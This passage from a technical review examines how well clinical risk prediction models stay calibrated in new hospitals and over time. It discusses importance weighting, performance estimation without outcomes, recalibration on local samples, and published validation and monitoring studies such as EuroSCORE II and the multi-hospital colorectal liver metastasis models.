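| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
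| Camera photos to Amazon photos | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Compared with ordinary recalibration, weights alone greatly reduced the error in the first row, increased it in the second and third, and made almost no difference in the last. New features helped in most cases. In a risk model, however, features that make two hospitals look alike may do so by dropping a covariate that matters, such as smoking. People with the same features can then have different risks in the two hospitals, even if people with the same covariates have the same risk in both.

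*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, also from 2020, tests weighting separately from the problem of estimating the weights. In one set of experiments, the researchers knew the correct weights because they mixed photographs of two kinds of object in chosen proportions, for example 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. In that example, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's predictions, gave an error of 0.163 without weights, 0.040 with weights and 0.037 when fitted to outcomes from the target. Changing only how common each class is produces label shift. It is also covariate shift here because each photograph shows one object or the other, so its true class probability is 0 or 1 in both populations, which is rarely the case for medical risks. Adding noise to the weights could raise the error above that of the uncalibrated model, and with few validation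 images, weighting could be worse than not weighting.

Results with estimated weights were mixed. Across 12 shifts between four collections of pictures, such as clip art and product photos, weighting lowered the error of Platt scaling in 11 and left it unchanged in one. It lowered the error of temperature scaling in six and raised it in the other six. Weighted Platt scaling was still worse than the uncalibrated model in four of the 12. Without outcomes of its own, a hospital can't tell whether weighting has made its model's calibration better or worse.

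### Estimating performance on census data

Białek and colleagues ran a much larger test on tabular data, which are closer to medical records. Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), fits the weighted calibration curve and uses it to estimate how often the model's yes-or-no predictions are right. If the curve gives a person a risk of 0.3 and the model predicts "no", PAPE counts the prediction as 70% correct. They prove that the error of this estimate is at most the curve's remaining calibration error in the target population.

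The researchers used American census data from the 50 states for five tasks, such as predicting a person's income class. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and tested them on 2017 and 2018. The tests covered 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 959 combinations of dataset and model. Errors were measured in units of the ordinary sampling variation of a batch of 2,000, so chance alone produces an average error of about 0.8 even if the true performance is constant.

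The average error in estimating accuracy was 1.62 when performance was assumed to be the same as in 2016, 1.08 with an unweighted calibration curve, 1.04 with the 2016 outcomes weighted directly, and 0.97 with PAPE. PAPE was also best for the AUC and for F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Most of the gain came before any weighting, since the error above the floor of 0.8 fell from 0.82 to 0.28 with the unweighted curve and then to 0.17 with PAPE. The shift between consecutive census years is presumably mild, so most batches needed little correction by weighting, although PAPE's advantage was greater when performance had changed a lot. Białek and colleagues warn that their method needs more data as the number of covariates grows, and that it doesn't work when the true risk at given covariates changes.

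### Weighting in clinical data

Weighting is still rare in clinical prediction. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2023 and found 18 papers on developing models that keep their performance in new populations. They list only one of these under density ratio weighting.

Elayan and colleagues tested a version of it in their 2025 paper on case-mix shift, using 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside the hospital within 90 days of discharge. They split the patients into source and target sets in nine scenarios and used a logistic regression on seven covariates to estimate how similar each source patient was to the target set. In the fit, each target patient had a weight of 1, and the source patients' weights were either capped at 1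 or rescaled. The cap keeps the total weight of the source patients from exceeding their number. They call this total the effective sample size, but it differs from the quantity defined by the formula above. In the two-group example, the total would be 1,000 before any cap, while the formula gives 735.

When the case-mix had partly shifted and the target set was too small to build its own model, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the best of the methods. With a large enough target set, a model built only on target patients did slightly better, with a slope of 0.95 against 0.92. When the shift was complete, both models had a slope of 0.77 with a small target set and 0.94 with a large one, probably because few source patients resembled the target. The method needs some target outcomes, so these results don't show whether a hospital can do without them. The slopes come from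 bootstrap checks on the patients used to develop the models, and the data contain only 351 events, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that one model is better calibrated.

### The expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues also object to importance weighting because it is unstable when density ratios are large. Their training method, published at ICML in 2026, tries to make a model satisfy the condition in their expectation consistency theorem. They train an extra network output on the source data to estimate p(x). They then sort predictions into bins and penalize the network for any difference between source and target in a bin's average estimated p(x), giving more weight to bins that are common in the target.

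They compared the method with earlier ones on three collections of digit images, training on two and testing on the third. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent for the LeNet-5 network, averaged over 10 runs. TransCal uses importance weights, DRL trains for the worst plausible shift, and PseudoCal creates artificial labeled images by blending target images.

| Target | No recalibration | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Recalibrated on target labels |
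|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The new method had the lowest error of the methods without target labels in eight of the nine combinations of network and target. Its lead over the runner-up was usually small, and the runner-up differed between targets. For anyone deciding whether to do without outcomes, the comparison with recalibration using target labels (last column) matters more. That recalibration gave errors between 0.3% and 2.5%, and the new method's errors were from two to more than 70 times as high.

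House numbers and handwritten digits hardly overlap, so the SVHN row is an extreme case for any method. The new method avoids large weights, but it relies on an estimate of p(x) for target images that may be unlike anything in the source. If that estimate were accurate in the target, it would itself be a calibrated prediction. The method also retrains the network, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate the ICI of a fixed model it has bought.

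### Why a small sample of target outcomes is still needed

Every method in this section assumes that the true risk at given covariates is the same in both populations, and the estimate can't be used to check this. In the earlier example of a disease with one symptom, a covariate shift and a label shift fitted the target's covariates equally well. Patients with the same prediction have the same covariates and so the same weight, which means the weighted curve lies on the diagonal. The estimated ICI is therefore 0 for this target, as it would be for any other, but the true ICI for this target is 0.22 if the shift is a label shift.

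The only direct check is to observe outcomes in the target population, and a small sample can be enough to find a large error. In the symptom example, the weighted source data imply an outcome rate of 28%, and a label shift implies 50%. A hospital that diagnosed 100 randomly chosen target patients with a reference test would expect 28 outcomes in the first case and 50 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 5, so it could almost certainly tell the two apart. Detecting smaller errors requires more patients. Measuring a rate near 28% to within five percentage points takes about 310, and estimating the whole calibration curve takes more.

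A sensible first check is to compare the outcome rate in the sample with the rate estimated from the weighted source data. Agreement doesn't prove that the calibration curve is right, since errors at low and high risks can cancel, but a clear disagreement is enough to reject the weighted estimate.

The hospital can also choose its sample to include more of the patients the source data covers least. If 10% of target patients are over 80 and the source has none, a random sample of 100 would include about 10 of them. Their outcome rate would have a standard error of about 0.14, too large to detect an error of 0.15. Sampling 50 patients over 80 would reduce the standard error to 0.06. To estimate the ICI for the whole hospital, the analyst weights each sampled patient by the inverse of their probability of selection, which is known exactly because the hospital set it.

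For a ten-year risk, the hospital can't collect new outcomes in time, but it may be able to apply the model to its own patients' records from ten years ago. However, those patients received the treatments of that time.

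## Validation in other cohorts and monitoring over time

A hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can compute the ICI directly, without assuming that people with the same covariates have the same risk everywhere. Published validations show how much the calibration of risk models worsens in practice, but they seldom identify the cause.

### One operation at six hospitals

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery to remove colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They separated patients who had surgery alone from those who also had chemotherapy, which gave five cohorts for each treatment, each with 70 to 1,058 patients. They trained three kinds of model on each cohort to predict recurrence within five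 years from seven covariates, such as the number and size of the tumors. They then tested the models on the other four cohorts and averaged the ICI over the three kinds of model.

After surgery alone, the proportion of patients free of recurrence at five years was 22% at Johns Hopkins, 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama, 54% at the Cleveland Clinic and 62% in Graz. The models trained at Johns Hopkins had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Validating them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have suggested that they stay calibrated at almost any hospital.

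The recorded covariates seem to explain little of the failure in Graz. The five-year risk was 78% at Johns Hopkins and 38% in Graz. If the models overestimated risk along the whole curve, an ICI of 0.35 means that their average prediction in Graz was about 73%. So the Graz patients' covariates lowered the predicted risk by about 5 percentage points, while the actual risk was 40 points lower. Differences in treatment or in unrecorded features of the tumors probably account for most of the gap, though models trained on 157 patients may also have underestimated the effects of the recorded covariates.

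Across the 20 pairs of training and test cohorts for surgery alone, the ICI tended to rise with the distance between the two cohorts, with a rank correlation of 0.614 (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly). For surgery with chemotherapy, the correlation was 0.738. The distance was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more common each combination of covariates and outcome is in the training cohort than in the test cohort. It therefore grows under either a covariate shift or an outcome-model change, so the correlation can't show which of them harmed calibration.

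Bertsimas and colleagues also tried a simpler distance, the difference between two cohorts' five-year recurrence rates, which ignores the covariates. Its correlation with the ICI was 0.803 for surgery alone and 0.737 with chemotherapy, so it did at least as well. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model's average prediction in its training cohort is close to that cohort's outcome rate. If the average changes little in the test cohort, the ICI is at least roughly the difference between the two outcome rates. The 20 pairs reuse the same five cohorts, so they are not independent, and the p-values, all 0.004 or lower, overstate the evidence.

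With outcomes from every hospital, the researchers could have tried to separate covariate shift from a change in the outcome model. Weighting each training cohort to match the test cohort's covariates gives the ICI that covariate shift alone would produce. Any difference from the actual ICI would suggest that the outcome model had changed, at least where the cohorts' covariates overlap. With cohorts this small, the estimates might have been too noisy to use.

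A model can be miscalibrated even in a new cohort that resembles its development cohort. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) describes a model built on 928 patients and tested on 152 later ones. The outcome rate was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and none of the six predictors differed significantly between them. But the calibration slope was only 0.58, which means the predictions were too extreme. The model may have overfitted its development data, which comparing the two cohorts wouldn't reveal.

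A low ICI may also come with predictions that are of little use. The constant model has an ICI of 0 but doesn't help decide whom to treat, and the models trained in Graz are a milder case. They were fairly well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, which also has low-risk patients, but their predicted risks ran only from about 0.20 to 0.45, and using them to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone. Models from Yokohama and Rotterdam gave Johns Hopkins patients risks from about 0.3 to 0.9 and led to better decisions than treating everyone or no one over a good range of thresholds.

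The researchers also tried to make the models work better at other hospitals without using data from those hospitals. They took the average recurrence rate and its spread from a meta-analysis, sorted each cohort's patients into eight groups by predicted risk, and gave more weight to the groups that the meta-analysis implied were more common in the wider population. This lowered the average external ICI for three of the five surgery-alone cohorts and four of the five chemotherapy cohorts, by about 5% to more than 50%. The improvements were largest where the unweighted models had done worst, and the ranking of patients barely changed.

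The paper describes these weights as a correction for concept shift, which seems mistaken. Each weight depends only on the predicted risk, which depends only on the covariates. Weighting by covariates changes how common each kind of patient is but not the recurrence rate within each kind, so the models still learn the training hospital's recurrence rates. The weights more likely help because the models fit imperfectly. A survival tree gives everyone in a branch the same prediction, and the weights change which patients influence that prediction most.

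### When the outcome rate changes

The three pretrained networks in Ebrahim's study, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, are tabular foundation models. Each takes the table of development patients as a prompt and returns a risk for each new patient, without fitting any coefficients. Ebrahim registered the study in October 2026, before running the main simulation.

Ebrahim compared the networks with a logistic regression that uses a penalty to keep its coefficients stable when outcomes are few. The 48 planned simulation scenarios combined four shapes of the true risk, outcome rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and development samples of 200 to 3,000 people. On the true ICI, each network matched the regression within a prespecified margin in 40 to 44 scenarios. The networks were better only with 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%.

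In those simulations the test patients came from the same population as the development patients. In the real stroke and sepsis data, the outcome rate differed sharply between the two groups:

| | Stroke trial | Sepsis admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death or dependency at six months | Death during the admission |
| Development patients | Britain | Admissions outside the Sepsis-3 definition |
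| Test patients | Other countries | Admissions that meet the definition |
| Outcome rate, development | 80% | 4.9% |
| Outcome rate, test | 55% | 19% |
| ICI of the unchanged models | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| ICI after recalibration on 500 local patients | 0.014 to 0.023 | 0.025 to 0.033 |

No model stayed calibrated in either case, and increasing the development sample from 200 to 3,000 patients didn't help. The foundation models did no better than the regression overall, and TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 had a slightly higher ICI at every sample size.

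On the log-odds scale, the models' predictions were too high by 1.1 to 1.5 in the stroke data and too low by 1.2 to 1.5 in the sepsis data. The outcome rates differ by 1.2 and 1.5 on the same scale, so almost the whole change in outcome rate became miscalibration. This suggests that either the change was not a covariate shift or the models were wrong at some covariate values, since otherwise the predictions would have followed the outcome rate.

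The reason is clear for sepsis. The models used only a patient's age, sex and number of septic episodes, and left out organ dysfunction, which the Sepsis-3 definition requires. The reason is less clear for stroke, because those models had 20 covariates. It may be care after the stroke or how doctors judged dependency, since death within 14 days in the same trial showed no comparable change.

### Recalibrating on local patients

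Ebrahim drew 500 patients at random from each test population. He fitted a logistic regression of their outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risk to get a new intercept and slope, then evaluated the corrected predictions on the remaining patients. The ICI fell by about nine-tenths in the stroke data and by about three-quarters in the sepsis data. It fell less when he fitted the correction on 100 patients.

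The size of the local sample limits how low the ICI can go. An outcome rate of 55% estimated from 500 patients has a standard error of 0.022, so a correction of the overall level will typically miss by about 0.018. With 100 patients, the typical miss would be 0.04. The stroke models had final ICIs between 0.014 and 0.023, about as good as 500 patients allow. The sepsis models' final ICIs were well above their corresponding typical miss of 0.014, so some real miscalibration probably remained.

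For the same reason, recalibration can make calibration worse. In the simulations, where the local patients came from the development population, recalibrating on 500 patients raised the true ICI of the regression and two of the networks by 0.004 to 0.011 when the models had been developed on 3,000 patients. Recalibration had replaced an estimate of the overall risk level from 3,000 people with one from 500. Recalibrating on only 100 local patients worsened models developed on 500 people. In one scenario the ICI of TabPFN-3.5 rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Isotonic recalibration, which can fit any rising curve, did worst with both sample sizes.

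Recalibration within the same population helped when the original model was poor. A regression model developed on 200 people with an outcome rate of 3% had an ICI of 0.019, which fell to 0.008 after recalibration on 500 people.

Ebrahim advises recalibrating on at least 500 local patients if the development sample was small or the population differs, and leaving the model alone if a large development sample came from the same population. The number of outcomes probably matters more than the number of patients. A sample of 500 sepsis patients with a 19% death rate includes about 95 deaths, but a sample of the same size with a 1% death rate includes about 5.

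Passing a calibration test after recalibration is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. In simulations, Ebrahim recalibrated any model that failed one calibration test and then applied a second test. Only about half of the recalibrated models that passed the second test were adequately calibrated.

When local outcomes are few, it may be better to adjust fewer parts of the model. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that changing only the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model if the error was mainly in the overall level and the slope had stayed stable. This fits the simulations by Elayan and colleagues, in which refitting the intercept corrected a changed outcome rate but not a changed association. Ma, Jia and Zhang also found that a more recent model was not necessarily better.

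### Two models whose calibration carried over

Yasar and colleagues tested a gene-based model of death from brain tumors that stayed about as well calibrated in other cohorts as in the development cohort. They developed it on 404 patients in a Chinese collection, then fixed the coefficients and the baseline risk. At 36 months the ICI was 0.053 in the development patients, 0.067 in 222 other patients from the Chinese collection, and 0.045 in 664 patients from another country. The foreign cohort had 8% fewer deaths than predicted. Its calibration slope was 1.18, which means the predictions were slightly too moderate.

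The researchers did adapt the model's inputs to the new patients, however, by rescaling each gene's measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the foreign cohort. This removes any difference in average gene activity between the cohorts, whether it comes from laboratory equipment or from the patients. Other ways of rescaling barely changed how well the model ranked patients, but they could still have raised the ICI. Good calibration also doesn't show that the chosen genes were unusually predictive, since 15% of 1,000 random sets of 20 genes from the same pool of candidates ranked the foreign patients at least as well.

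Yasar and colleagues then tested whether recalibration would help. They split the foreign cohort in half at random 50 times, re-estimated the slope and baseline risk on one half, and calculated the ICI on the other:

| Months after diagnosis | ICI before recalibration | ICI after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 24 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 36 | 0.058 | 0.047 |
| 60 | 0.066 | 0.053 |

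Recalibration helped at the three later times but was clearly harmful at 12 months, so they kept the original model. The 60-month result is weak evidence because only 68 of the 664 patients were still under observation by then.

*Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis for 3-year mortality* (2026), a registry study of prostate cancer that had already spread at diagnosis, found stable calibration over time, although three-year mortality from the cancer fell from 56% to 45% over 11 years of diagnosis. Models trained on all years but one and tested on the year left out had a pooled calibration slope of 1.02, and their average prediction was about right. That test is lenient because the training data include years after the test year, but the slope was still 0.97 for models trained only on earlier years. Pooling can hide yearly errors that cancel out, so a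 hospital using such a model should check the latest year separately.

### Does calibration hold better for prognostic models?

The liver, stroke, sepsis, brain tumor and prostate models all predict later events. According to van Amsterdam's theory, such models should stay calibrated when the case-mix changes, but only two of the five clearly did. The theory assumes that the true risk at each covariate value is the same everywhere, so these results don't refute it, but they do suggest that the assumption often fails for prognostic models with few covariates.

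Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 published validations of 342 models. He measured each change in AUC relative to how far the original AUC was above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −0.20. As the theory predicts, the change varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with a variance about eight times as large (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

Only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the ratio could reflect how those models happened to be tested, for instance in hospitals similar to the original ones. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that labeling every diagnostic model as a prediction from effects may be too crude. The review he took the validations from had no numerical calibration data, so he did not test the other half of the theory, that calibration should be more stable for prognostic models.

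*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and colleagues, describes a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from patients being more alike in the validation data. Van Amsterdam's theory describes this effect of case-mix on discrimination, but the effect doesn't explain the other two-thirds of the drop.

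The other study validated a prognostic model of death in hospital from COVID-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. On average, only 65% as many deaths occurred as the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths in a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Calibration was so unstable that in the next hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. The slope of 0.50 also shows that the model did not give the correct risk at every covariate value, so the theorem never applied to it.

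Poor external calibration is not always a result of the shift. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital after surgery, using records of 99,735 operations in South Korea and 74,255 in China. They trained one neural network on most of the Korean operations and another on most of the Chinese ones, then tested each network in both countries on operations that it had not seen:

| Trained in | Tested in | AUC | Calibration slope | Expected calibration error |
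|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | South Korea | 0.937 | 0.35 | 0.054 |
| South Korea | China | 0.878 | 0.28 | 0.063 |
| China | China | 0.907 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| China | South Korea | 0.908 | 0.49 | 0.067 |

Both networks were badly calibrated from the start. One had a slope of only 0.35 at home, so its slope of 0.28 in another country was not a large drop, and the Chinese network's slope was better abroad than at home. Fewer than 1% of patients in these test sets died, so with an expected calibration error of about 0.05, the average predicted risk was probably several times too high. The likely cause is that training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which pushed the predicted risks up. When a validation study reports calibration only in the target cohort, readers can't tell whether the model was already miscalibrated or lost calibration in the transfer.

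### Following one model over time

Surgeons replaced the original EuroSCORE with EuroSCORE II in 2012, mainly because the old model increasingly overestimated the risk of death after heart surgery. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) followed EuroSCORE II through 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The study evaluated the model every three months so that each interval would contain about 100 deaths.

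EuroSCORE II overestimated mortality in every quarter. Average predicted risk ranged from 3.4% to 4.2%, while observed mortality ranged from 1.9% to 3.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. The calibration slope stayed around 1 and the AUC between 0.82 and 0.89. Over the seven years the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%, but van Dijk and colleagues saw no substantial change in the model's performance. Much of the quarterly movement was probably chance, since a ratio based on about 100 deaths has a standard error of about 0.07.

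The study that tracked EuroSCORE II by quarter didn't report the ICI. In the quarter with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.50, the ICI must have been at least 0.019, because the average prediction exceeded the observed rate by that much. Two of the four models in Austin and Steyerberg's heart-attack study had a higher ICI, but in the EuroSCORE II quarter a gap of 0.019 meant that the predicted risk was on average twice the actual risk. An ICI for a rare outcome should therefore be reported with the outcome rate.

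In other studies too, discrimination changed little while calibration worsened. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury developed in 2003 on patients in United States veterans' hospitals and followed until 2012. The c-statistic stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) describes a model of severe tooth loss trained on an American health survey from 2016. By 2024 the AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so the model overestimated risk. In a different national survey, the same unchanged model underestimated risk, with a ratio of 1.35.

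Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals, with about 370,000 hospital stays in total. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on each later year up to 2021. The AUC didn't change significantly for any model. The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at one hospital, mostly at high predicted risks, while those for kidney injury remained stable. The team suspects this is because laboratory values defined kidney injury, whereas the other two diagnoses came from discharge codes, and coding habits change.

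The expected calibration error did not clearly increase for any model, probably because few patients had the high predicted risks at which the calibration curves had shifted. The ICI also weights errors by the number of patients at each predicted risk, so it could fail to reflect the same change.

The decision analysis was also insensitive to a rise in alerts. At that hospital, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Net benefit didn't change significantly, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models were as useful as before. But the alert threshold was a predicted risk of 2.7%, at which net benefit weights 36 needless alerts the same as one missed case. Five extra needless alerts per 100 patients therefore hardly change it, though they may well lead nurses to take the alerts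 less seriously.

Monitoring can also trigger corrections. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) follows models for mortality, readmission and pneumonia from 2014 to 2023. A monitoring system recalibrated each model when its calibration drifted, updating the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates stabilized the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but didn't restore their accuracy. For the readmission model, they restored both calibration and accuracy. Correcting the probabilities therefore isn't always enough, because a model can also become worse at identifying who is at risk.

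A covariate's association with the outcome may seem to change over time only because the hospitals or patients in the data change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) examined ten years of intensive care records from one Polish region and found that the association with death varied over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics. Adjusting for which centers contributed data reduced that number to 12, and further adjusting for recorded case-mix reduced it to six. Without these adjustments, an analyst would have greatly overestimated how much the outcome model had changed.

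Monitoring studies seem to rarely use the ICI, relying instead on the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the calibration slope or the expected calibration error. A single hospital has good reason to avoid the raw index because it is biased upward, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe. The 16 Dutch heart centers each perform about 230 operations a quarter. At a mortality of 2.8%, chance differences in the death rate alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average ICI of about 0.009, nearly as large as EuroSCORE II's real average overestimate of about one percentage point. A single center would also need almost four years to collect 100 deaths. Adding up the signed difference between observed and predicted deaths over several quarters would probably reveal miscalibration sooner.

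### Why no model is finally validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A calibration curve that lies close to the diagonal with a narrow confidence interval supports only the conclusion that the predicted risks were appropriate in that setting at that time. They also question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, since developers may then pick the one setting where the model does well. The Johns Hopkins liver models show that this would be easy to do.

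Good results at tens of locations with recent data would be reassuring but would still not guarantee good performance at the next location. Suppose a researcher tests a model at randomly chosen hospitals and finds it well calibrated at all of them. After 5 hospitals, the data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with poor calibration at up to 45% of all hospitals. After 10 hospitals the figure is 26%, and after 30 it is 10%. Hospitals in validation studies are seldom a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The calculation also does not cover future years.

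They expect performance to vary, so they recommend that developers use data from several places and leave out one place at a time to measure how much performance differs between them. They also recommend that a hospital validate a model on its own patients before installing it, then monitor it and update it if calibration becomes a problem. This is sound advice for a large hospital. A small one may see too few outcomes to follow it and would have to pool its data with other hospitals. The pooled estimate applies to each hospital only if their true risks are similar, but five-year recurrence rates after the same liver operation ranged from 38% to 78%.
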